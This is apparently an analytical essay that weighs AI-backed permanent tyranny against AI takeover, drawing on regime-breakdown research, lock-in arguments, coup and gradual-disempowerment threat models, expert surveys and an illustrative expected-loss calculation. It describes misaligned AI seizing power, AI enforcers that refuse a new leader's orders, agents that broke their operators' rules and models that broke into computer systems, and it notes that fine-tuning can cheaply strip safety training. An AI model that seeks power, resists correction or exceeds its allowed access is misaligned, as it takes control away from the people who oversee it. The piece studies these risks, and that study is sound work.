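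Voting is where discrimination could most directly keep a ruling party in power, and where small error rates could matter most. Suppose a state's software for removing ineligible people from the electoral roll wrongly removed 0.1 per cent of one million eligible voters in one group and 1 per cent of one million in another, the same rates as in the facial recognition example. The first group would lose 1,000 voters and the second 10,000. If the second group mostly supported the opposition, and its members learned of their removal only when they arrived to vote, errors of this size could decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. None of the documented cases above went that far. A court could restore the voters' registrations, but it would have to do so before election day, whereas Leysner needed nine years to contest her tax bill.

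## Whether AI-backed rule could last indefinitely

A ruler who rigs the electoral roll can still lose power through a coup, strikes or old age, and no government has shown that it can escape such dangers for good. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) catalogues more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016, and opens with the remark that all political regimes eventually die. It defines a regime as the rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, so the list includes democracies, and giving women the vote can count as the end of one regime and the start of another. Many of the 1,900 were not tyrannies, but the list shows what a permanent tyranny would have to survive.

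### How autocracies have ended

Coups ended the most of these regimes, followed by changes that the people in power guided, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Breakdowns also come in waves. About a fifth of all regimes broke down in 1848, the year of revolutions in Europe, compared with 1 to 5 per cent a year between 1880 and the First World War. Breakdowns have also been relatively rare since 1995, but earlier quiet periods did not last.

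AI might close each of the main routes by which autocracies have ended, though only if other things were true as well.

| Route | How AI might close it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Split in the elite | Software reads officials' messages and finds the plotters, or does the officials' work | The ruler alone controls the software and needs few colleagues |
| Coup | Armed machines guard the ruler and ignore the plotters | Nobody else, including the engineers, can command the machines or switch them off |
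| Uprising | Surveillance finds organisers early, and machines fire when soldiers would refuse | Machines can hold a city, and the regime can manage without the people who strike |
| Succession crisis | AI screens possible successors or keeps enforcing the founder's instructions | Screening detects private doubts, or successors cannot change the instructions |
| Economic failure | AI workers keep up output and pay for the police | The economy needs few willing people, and its supply of chips and energy is safe |
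| Foreign pressure | AI designs weapons that deter invaders | The regime keeps pace with its rivals |

Economic failure usually works through one of the other routes. Djuve and colleagues find that poverty and slow growth raise the risk of breakdown, and that poverty is strongly linked to uprisings in particular.

Machines that replaced soldiers would give a ruler only limited help in an uprising. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examined 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which the police could no longer contain largely peaceful protests and the dictator needed the army. The army attacked the protesters in 19 cases, abandoned the dictator in 15 and staged a coup in six. A year later, seven of the 19 rulers whose armies attacked were still in office, compared with two of the other 21. If obedient machines had given all 40 rulers the survival rate of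 the first group, about 15 would have still been in office after a year instead of nine. This estimate is rough because armies may be more willing to shoot for a ruler who looks likely to win.

Most of the rulers who fell after a crackdown lost the support of their own side. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a strike by shipyard workers, and then the party leader's colleagues in the Politburo pushed him out. Replacing the soldiers would not have saved him unless he could also have done without the Politburo.

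The fall of a ruler doesn't necessarily end the oppression. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, found that only 20 per cent of autocrats' departures led to democracy. The share was 45 per cent after revolts and 10 per cent after coups. A general who seized power in a country with AI surveillance would inherit its cameras and files.

Nor does the death of a ruler usually bring down the regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still intact a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent after other kinds of exit. But a very long-lived regime has to manage this again and again. At 87 per cent each time, its chance of surviving five successions in a row is

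0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

If each leader ruled for 20 years, the regime would have only a 50% chance of lasting a century, even if succession were the only threat to it. The real odds may be better, because regimes that survive the first succession or two are probably sturdier.

### Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat"

The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the great weakness of the most oppressive regimes. His chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), is about governments that try to remake human behaviour, as Stalin's and Mao's did. He thinks ordinary dictatorships, which are less ambitious, already last quite well.

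Nazi rule lasted less than 13 years, but it took a military defeat to end it, since Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Nikita Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor would count both regimes as having survived their leaders' deaths, but living under them became far less dangerous.

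Caplan denies that economic failure forced these changes. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. This seems to conflict with the link that Djuve and colleagues find between poverty and regime breakdown. Extreme terror might explain the difference, since a hungry population may be unable to rebel as long as its leaders are willing to keep killing.

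In Caplan's account, the leaders became less willing because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this comparison by cutting itself off, but it would then miss foreign ideas and fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk. This can take a long time. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American warships forced the country open in the 1850s, and the last shogun fell within 15 years.

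Caplan worries most about a totalitarian world government, which would have no neighbours to envy or fear and could stagnate in safety. He estimates a 5 per cent chance that one will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if that number falls to one.

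These figures imply something about world government itself. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two possibilities, a single world government, with probability q, or no fall in the number of countries. Then

0.25q + 0.001(1 − q) = 0.05

which makes q about 0.2. Yet Caplan also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least even odds, his own figures put the risk above 12 per cent. He admits that the numbers are guesswork and offers them to make disagreements clearer, which in this case they do.

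Technology matters in Caplan's argument mainly if it solves the problem of succession. Better surveillance would expose more dissidents, but the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people in fear by jailing only a few thousand a year. Sceptics within the party, who had kept their doubts to themselves, ended the system. Caplan therefore worries more about brain scans that could reveal such doubts, genetic selection for obedience, and drugs that might keep a dictator alive for centuries. His estimate falls to 3 per cent if cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality arrives and parents control its use, but rises to 10 per cent if governments regulate it extensively.

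The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. Longer lives would make successions rarer but would not protect dictators from coups.

Caplan mentions AI only in a footnote, where he discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion to him that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thinks it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves long enough to do so. He does not consider whether AI could carry on a dead ruler's policies.

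### "AGI and Lock-in"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They do not predict that anyone will do this. The goals could be benign, but the same methods would work for a tyrant.

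According to the argument, human institutions change because people die. A constitution's text can survive for centuries, but once the people who understood its intended meaning are gone, their successors interpret it differently. A computer can store a complete AI system and run it again later, so an understanding of the intended meaning could survive along with the text. If computers could emulate human brains, a regime could even preserve its founders and ask them to settle hard cases.

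Storage is never perfect, so the goals would also need error correction. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its instructions and compares them every day. If each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of developing a fault before the next comparison, the chance that at least two are faulty is about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

or three in a million. As long as only one copy is faulty, the other two outvote it and the regime repairs it. More copies and more frequent checks would make an undetected change rarer still.

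The third element is loyal AI enforcement, since preserved goals have no effect unless someone acts on them. AI systems that shared the goals would staff the police, the army and the ministries. They would not grow old or envy foreigners, and they could watch one another as well as the population. If Stalin had left such a system behind, the camp guards would still have been following his orders when Khrushchev took power.

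All this assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue the chosen goals. It also assumes an institution that starts out strong enough to defend itself against everyone else, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

Holden Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his own treatment of that idea "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it is still an argument about machines that nobody has built.

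### What could still break such a regime

AI might drift away from its instructions. Finnveden and colleagues' safeguard is to keep original copies of the AI systems, check working copies against them and restart any that have changed. That would catch random faults and gradual drift, but not a flaw that was there from the beginning, because every copy would share it. If training had taught the guards to earn high scores for reporting loyalty, for instance, error correction would preserve that mistake.

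A regime that never updated its AI would also have trouble with new weapons and new kinds of crime. If it did update, each generation would have to pass on its goals to a more capable one. If each transfer had a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of the goals surviving 100 generations would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. But AI systems could get better at checking their successors, so the risk might shrink with each generation. They could also stop upgrading once they had no rivals left, as Caplan's stagnant world government could.

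The rulers may disagree or change their minds. Three generals who seize power together could program the machines to act only when all three agree, but then any one of them could block every decision. If two are enough, each general has reason to fear the other two. A single dictator avoids this problem but may come to regret his own orders, or hand power to a child who regrets them.

One reply is that the founder could tell the machines to reject any later change, but they would then refuse his own new orders too, including an order to correct a mistake. If he keeps the power to amend, whoever inherits or steals it can use it to reform the system, as Gorbachev used his office to reform the Soviet Union. Fanatics might accept the loss of control for the sake of their cause, and so might a dying ruler who distrusted his heirs. But most rulers have preferred to keep the power to change their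 minds, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that lock-in would happen even if it became possible.

Unforeseen shocks are harder to assess. Caplan points out that officials' fear of reporting bad news also leaves totalitarian governments badly prepared for disasters. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But these governments can respond well to dangers they take seriously, because they can devote a whole economy to them.

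Finnveden and colleagues would reply that AI officials need not fear their ruler, and that a regime could spread copies of itself so widely that no earthquake or epidemic could destroy them all. The second point is fairly convincing for disasters that strike one place at a time, but less so for a fault in software that every police station runs, because more copies would only spread the fault.

### Oppression without a world government

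*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, considers the danger less pressing than some others because it requires several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. But 80,000 Hours notes that people who gained power through AI could use the same advantage to secure it, so a regime that managed the first step would be better placed for the second.

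A regime can also be inescapable for its own people without dominating the world. Amodei fears a world of evenly matched autocracies, in which none could defeat the others but each could repress its own people indefinitely. China's government, for example, needs no conquests to rule more than a billion people.

Caplan drew a similar scenario from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If a few totalitarian states divided the world between them, their officials would see nothing better abroad, and permanent hostility between the states would help keep those officials fervent. He thought such a world would be less stable than one under a single government, because any state that liberalised would make the others look bad.

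Advanced AI could weaken that check in two ways. A closed country with its own AI researchers might keep inventing things without sending students or officials abroad, which would remove the main drawback of isolation. And if machines did the officials' work, it would matter much less whether officials envied people elsewhere. An AI-backed autocracy might then last alongside thriving democracies. If so, Caplan's 0.1 per cent is only limited reassurance, because it covers only the risk of a totalitarian world government.

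A rival state with AI of similar quality would still be dangerous to such a regime, because it would have strong reason to search for flaws in the machines that guard the ruler and to supply dissidents with AI of their own. Invasion is less likely to free anyone. Nuclear weapons might stop an autocracy from conquering its neighbours, but they would also stop the neighbours from overthrowing it. If the neighbours were autocracies too, a successful invasion would only replace one autocracy with another.

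### Decades, generations or as long as civilisation

"Lasting" oppression can mean very different things, and a little arithmetic shows how different. If a regime has the same chance p of falling each year, it has even odds of surviving for T years when

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/T)

A regime has an even chance of lasting 50 years if its annual risk of falling is about 1.4 per cent. For 1,000 years the risk must be 0.07 per cent, and for a million years, 0.00007 per cent. The typical modern dictatorship lasts about 25 years, which implies an annual risk of something like 4 per cent. Closing most of the routes to its downfall would not make it permanent. If four routes each contributed one percentage point and AI completely closed three, the regime would last 100 years on average.

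Stalin, Mao and many lesser dictators ruled for decades without AI. Ruling that long takes a loyal security force, enough money to pay it and a leader in reasonable health. Current AI can already help by making it easier to search phone records and identify protesters, though its measured effect on protest is moderate and its effect on regime survival is unproven.

To outlive its founder, a regime needs a way to choose successors who will keep the system going. Ruling parties and royal families have often managed this, and the Kim family in North Korea has handed over power twice since 1948. Present language models could help by reading everything that ambitious officials write and picking out those who seem lukewarm. But they would have trouble detecting a careful sceptic who had spent 30 years writing what the party wanted to read, and they could not stop a new leader from changing course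 once in office. Keeping the founder's policies in force against a successor's wishes would require machines that controlled the police and refused the new leader's orders.

Rule that lasts as long as civilisation would need everything Finnveden and colleagues describe: AI that can run an economy and an army without people, AI goals that stay the same through every upgrade, and either unchallengeable power or a permanent stalemate with rivals. Present AI cannot support this. The agents that broke their operators' rules in 2026 could not be relied on to uphold a constitution for a million years.

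History can't settle whether some future system could last indefinitely. *Against immortality*, a discussion of whether life extension would produce immortal dictators, argues that the average dictator matters less than the rare one who works out how to hold a country for 1,000 years. *When Dictators Die* (2016) counted 55 dictators in 2016. If 2 per cent of dictators could hold a country that long, about one of those 55 would have been able to, and for the first few decades he would have looked like any other dictator who was good at keeping power.

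The shorter kinds of rule could also lead to the longer ones. If present-day surveillance keeps a regime in power for an extra ten years, then when more capable AI arrives, the regime may still be there, with its own data centres and a security service that knows how to use them.

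## How the risks compare in likelihood and severity

Permanent oppression and loss of control are harder to compare because they overlap. The same advances in AI could lead to either, and some of the ways people could lose power are hard to assign to one or the other.

### AI takeovers and coups

Davidson and colleagues describe an AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup as nearly the same sequence of events:

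| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The sequences diverge at the second step, but the means of seizing power are much the same. A misaligned system and a group of plotters could both use hacking, new weapons and armed machines, so an army that hands more of its work to software becomes more vulnerable to both. Davidson and colleagues suggest that people who worry about AI takeover could learn from research on coups, since there are many past coups to study but no AI takeovers.

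A coup can also turn into an AI takeover if the plotters fail to notice that their AI is misaligned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) nevertheless lists loss of control and authoritarian lock-in as separate risks. It calls loss of control the default outcome if developers build superintelligence in the near term, a strong claim that depends on arguments like Christiano's about what training does to a system's goals. If it is right, few would-be dictators would get as far as a coup, because the AI they built would not obey them.

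### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could also lose power without any human or machine seizing it. According to the paper, governments and companies serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without people's labour, taxes and consent. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

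In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Most people would lose their wages, and with them their power as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. The companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying against laws that protected human workers, which would speed up the process.

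Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a year and its workers receive 60. After automation it produces 1,000, and the same people receive 80 through wages and benefits. They are a third richer, but their share has fallen from 60 to 8 per cent, so a strike or boycott would have little effect. This relative disempowerment could look like an economic boom. Absolute disempowerment would follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

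In this scenario, every AI system may be doing what its owner wants, so aligning each system would not be enough to prevent it. It could also happen without a tyrant. Company directors and ministers might dislike where things were heading and still go along, because anyone who refused would lose to a competitor.

The weakest part of the argument for gradual disempowerment is the claim that the process would be effectively irreversible. People would still own the companies and hold the votes, at least at first, and could tax AI profits and share them out. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has remained a democracy through decades of enormous oil revenue, although it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its people to work. A few owners may be more likely to keep their influence while everyone else loses theirs than all humans are to become powerless. Gradual disempowerment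 would then end in concentrated power, even though it began without anyone seeking it.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event caused by superintelligent AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

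Surveillance and discrimination are among the harms that could accumulate in this way, along with manipulation, misinformation and cyberattacks. In a hypothetical example, biased software drives a minority out of public life, surveillance silences journalists, and everyone else stops believing anything because of forged videos. The country could recover from any one of these. Then a cyberattack cuts off the electricity during a disputed election, and the public doesn't trust any court, newspaper or official enough to settle who won.

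In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the economy and the government could keep running smoothly but no longer benefit most people.

Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view could reconcile people who worry about existential risk with those who worry about present harms. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If harms accumulate, some of the harms that concern Gebru could be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears.

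It is hard to know how close a society is to collapse, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to find where such thresholds lie. The risk depends heavily on how fast a society recovers as well as how fast it is damaged. If disruptions remove five points of resilience a year and the society recovers four, it falls from 100 points to 40 in 60 years, but if it recovers five, it stays at 100. Nobody has measured either rate, so the accumulative hypothesis is a reason to take present harms more seriously but does not yet provide a probability of collapse.

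### Surveys and forecasts

The best-known estimates of the risk come from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal two years later.

One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which quotes the question, gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because some of the 1,321 respondents gave very high figures. The question set no deadline. It also combined extinction with disempowerment, and left unclear whether a world dictator who disempowered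 everyone else would count.

The survey measured respondents' concern about authoritarian rule, not how probable they thought it was. More than half thought AI "boosting authoritarian control" warranted substantial or extreme concern. This share cannot be compared with the 5 per cent, because someone may be extremely concerned about a likely harm and still think an unlikely one matters more.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every job. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for jobs, although the questions mean almost the same thing. Answers about extinction may be just as sensitive to wording. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complains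 in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Van Erven's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but it casts little doubt on the finding that many researchers are worried.

Estimates depend even more on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, attendees answered a similar question with a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent, but they had chosen to come. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

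*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the two risks directly. The researchers surveyed 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025, and between rounds showed them one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years, rating only those in their own fields. If governments and companies did nothing new, the average estimate was 18 per cent for concentrated power and about 17 per cent for AI pursuing its own goals. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the averages fell to 11 and 9 per cent.

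The gap between the two risks is too small to mean much. The 18 per cent estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 25 per cent, and a different group of experts rated each risk. The figures also look high. Even assuming countermeasures, experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

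Similar probabilities also don't mean that the experts considered the two outcomes equally bad. Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or global "authoritarian lock-in". They concede that lock-in might belong in the same category as more than 100 million deaths. Their definition of concentrated power also includes unfairly distributed benefits, so an expert who gave it a high probability could have been thinking mainly of money.

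Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel survey from May and June 2026 that asked about more precisely defined events. The answers depended on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. AI can already prove open theorems, which arguably puts it beyond the slow scenario, but it is still far from the rapid one in physical work.

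| Survey | Outcome | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from AI pursuing its own goals, by 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with countermeasures (means) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from concentrated power, by 2030 | 18%, or 11% with countermeasures (means) |
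| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | At least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian by 2040, up from two | About 25% if progress is rapid (median) |

The last two rows are weak evidence that oppression is the likelier danger. A democracy can turn authoritarian for reasons that have little to do with AI, and it can later turn back. The question about deaths includes killings by people using AI, and it leaves out any takeover that most people survive. Davidson gives a more relevant estimate in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence?*, where he puts the chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years at about 10 per cent. But his estimate doesn't cover the chance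 that a regime installed by such a coup would last for ever, which is the figure a comparison needs most.

Asking more people would probably not settle the matter, because people disagree about how AI will develop. In a study that first appeared in December 2025, Koçak and colleagues compared what podcast guests said about existential risk and found that 82 per cent of the opposing pairs of arguments really contradicted each other. One comparison was between Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

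LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments also apply to oppression, though Koçak and colleagues do not make this connection. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead. If he is right, a would-be world dictator would have as much trouble keeping one as a misaligned AI would. Yampolskiy's point that an existential disaster allows no second chance is equally true of a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Their dispute is therefore mostly about how dangerous advanced AI is overall, and resolving it might raise or lower estimates of both risks without showing which is greater.

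### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can show which assumptions decide the ranking. All the numbers in it are illustrative, and none is a forecast.

Suppose developers build AI powerful enough to overcome any human opposition, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it obeys whoever is in charge. If it disobeys, it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, which would destroy 90 per cent of the value of the future. The expected loss from an AI takeover is then

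0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09

or 9 per cent of the future's value. If the AI obeys, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone uses it to impose a worldwide tyranny, a 25 per cent chance that such a tyranny lasts indefinitely, and a loss of 80 per cent of the future's value if it does. The expected loss from oppression is

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.032

or 3.2 per cent. Tyranny is the likelier outcome here, at 16 per cent against 10, but takeover accounts for nearly three times the expected loss, mainly because most of the tyrannies eventually fall. The two losses would be equal if a tyranny had a 70 per cent chance of lasting.

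The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Loss from AI takeover | Loss from oppression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| A tyranny has a 70% chance of lasting, not 25% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| A takeover destroys 30% of the future's value, not 90% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Disobedient AI has a 10% chance of taking over, not 50% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| AI has a 95% chance of obeying, not 80% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
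| AI has a 50% chance of obeying, not 80% | 22.5% | 2.0% |

An AI takeover would destroy less value if people lost their influence but stayed alive and even prosperous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes this outcome from extinction and irreversible collapse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that losing control of AI would not necessarily be catastrophic, and compares it with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The comparison is reassuring about today's agents but less so about systems that can plan, since a virus does not respond to attempts to remove it.

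The chance that AI obeys is the only assumption in the table that affects both columns. Raising it increases the loss from oppression and reduces the loss from takeover. With the other numbers unchanged, the two losses are equal when this chance is about 92 per cent. Someone who thinks developers have nearly solved alignment should therefore worry more about oppression, while someone who shares Christiano's doubts should worry more about takeover. Different estimates of this chance may explain much of the disagreement over which danger is greater.

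The calculation is too simple because it treats obedience as all or nothing. AI that obeys imperfectly is good enough for surveillance but not for permanent rule, so a tyranny should be less likely to last if alignment is only fairly good. Gradual disempowerment fits neither column, because the AI obeys but nobody sets out to impose a tyranny.

Where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go depends on how many people already work on each risk, as well as on the expected loss. Davidson argues that work on AI-enabled coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people do it. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven concentration of power. This is a good argument for moving some effort there, though it gets weaker as more people join the field.

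### Tyranny or extinction

The calculation's estimates of the share of value lost are partly moral judgements. Most people who have lived under dictators have still wanted to live. They had friends and children, and they could hope to outlast the regime. A permanent tyranny would take away only the hope of outlasting it, and the 80 per cent loss in the example is based on the assumption that life under it would still be better than no life at all.

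A regime that tortured its subjects for ever could make the future worse than an empty one, a loss of more than 100 per cent. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, oppression would match takeover if the loss were 225 per cent, which means a future more bad than the best one is good. Even a small chance that extreme cruelty would last can weigh heavily in a calculation of this kind, though such a future may sound outlandish.

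Davidson suspects that a takeover by humans could be worse than one by AI. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he says that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, but developers try to reward only good behaviour and can watch a model far more closely than anyone can watch a child. The people most likely to seize power are probably worse than average, and AI seems less likely than people to hurt others out of sadism or revenge.

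Davidson acknowledges that an AI that seized power would be one whose training had gone badly wrong, so its values might be much worse than those of a typical model. He adds that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward efficiency, with little training in kindness, and could fill the future with activity of no value to anyone. He still leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalls that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

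The commenters' conclusion seems more plausible, at least for an ordinary dictator. A chatbot's politeness is weak evidence of how an AI would behave once nobody could correct it, and Claude models have already broken into real computer systems. Nearly all human rulers want people to exist in the future, even if only because they want admirers, whereas an AI with strange goals might have no use for people. But Davidson is right about the worst human rulers, and a contest for absolute power might well favour them.

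Forethought's note also raises the hope that even a callous ruler would become milder once he had no rivals to fear, and that AI could make him so rich that he could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to himself. But spite and fanaticism would remain, and 80,000 Hours adds that a secure ruler would have no incentive to look after people when their interests became inconvenient. Stalin and Mao starved millions while they were secure in power.

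The ranking changes if we count mainly the people alive today. Suppose only the next 50 years matter and any worldwide tyranny would last at least that long. The chance of its lasting for ever then no longer affects the calculation, and the expected loss from oppression rises to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12.8 per cent, against 9 per cent for takeover. People who give equal weight to everyone who might ever live will object that being born later doesn't make someone's suffering matter less.

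Present victims also have a claim to redress that such a sum leaves out. A police force wronged Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail after a false face match, and it owed him redress whatever the chance of human extinction. Being able to prevent more harm elsewhere does not excuse a government from correcting an injustice it has committed. This does not make present harms larger than future ones, but a lower ranking is no reason to neglect them.

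How bad oppression would be also depends on whether political freedom matters in itself or only because free people tend to live better. A gentle dictator could use AI to make everyone healthy and rich but never let them decide anything important. Someone who cares only about welfare might think that such a regime, if permanent, would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves might say 50 per cent. In the worked example, the expected loss from oppression would be 0.4 per cent on the first view and 2 per cent on the second.

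80,000 Hours gives further reasons to put the loss nearer the higher figure. If a few people made all the important decisions, the future would reflect fewer values and ways of life, and the rulers might never discover their moral mistakes. Slavery was legal in ancient Rome, and a permanent Roman government with obedient AI might have kept it forever. An AI takeover could make moral mistakes just as permanent, so valuing freedom makes both outcomes look worse. Valuing freedom matters most when assessing versions of either outcome in which people would have everything they needed but no say in decisions.

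## Whether measures against one risk worsen the other

In the worked comparison, making AI more likely to obey reduced the expected loss from takeover but increased the loss from oppression. Raising the chance of obedience from 80 to 95 per cent still halved the combined loss. Other ways of preventing loss of control also tend to strengthen whoever is in charge, and some may do much less good relative to the harm they cause.

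### Obedient AI and its owners

Published alignment methods could reassure a dictator who would otherwise fear that his AI might turn on him. One response would be to keep such methods secret. Another would be to slow AI development instead of making AI easier to control.

Keeping alignment methods secret would leave them with the companies and governments that discovered them, which are also the ones best placed to seize power. And if developers press on regardless of the danger, as Christiano expects, poor alignment would make AI more likely to take power for itself without keeping powerful AI away from tyrants.

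The effect also depends on the kind of research. A method that makes models follow instructions more exactly helps a dictator a great deal, whereas an experiment that catches a model deceiving its testers gives him nothing he can use and may add to his doubts about relying on AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise hold that the tradeoff varies with the technique.

### One project or several

Companies racing each other have a reason to skip safety tests. A single project, run by one government or several allied ones, could move more slowly and would have only one set of model weights to protect from theft.

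Suppose five projects each have a 1 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. Merging them would cut this to 1 per cent, even if the merged project were no more careful than the others. But if a coup would be as bad as losing control, the merger makes people safer only if it raises the chance of a coup by less than about four percentage points. Davidson and colleagues think a single project would make coups much more likely, and nobody can say whether "much" means two points or twenty.

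Several governments could share control of the project, each with a veto. That would help guard against one ambitious leader, but it would do less to stop the governments from agreeing to keep the best AI from everyone else.

### Open weights and resilience

A developer can also publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. No company or ministry can then cut users off, and outside researchers can examine the model closely. But the developer cannot recall the model, and anyone can remove its safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own retraining service, which OpenAI could have tightened, whereas a developer has no such control over retraining once the weights are public.

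Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to, because users with more computing power can do more with them. A dissident can use a model on a laptop for translation and security advice, while an interior ministry with a data centre can use it to do the work of thousands of analysts. Mali's surveillance platform continued to operate, using a different model, after Anthropic banned its builder. Groups with resources between these extremes, such as universities, smaller countries and rival companies, may gain the most from open weights, and they can act as a check on the leading developers.

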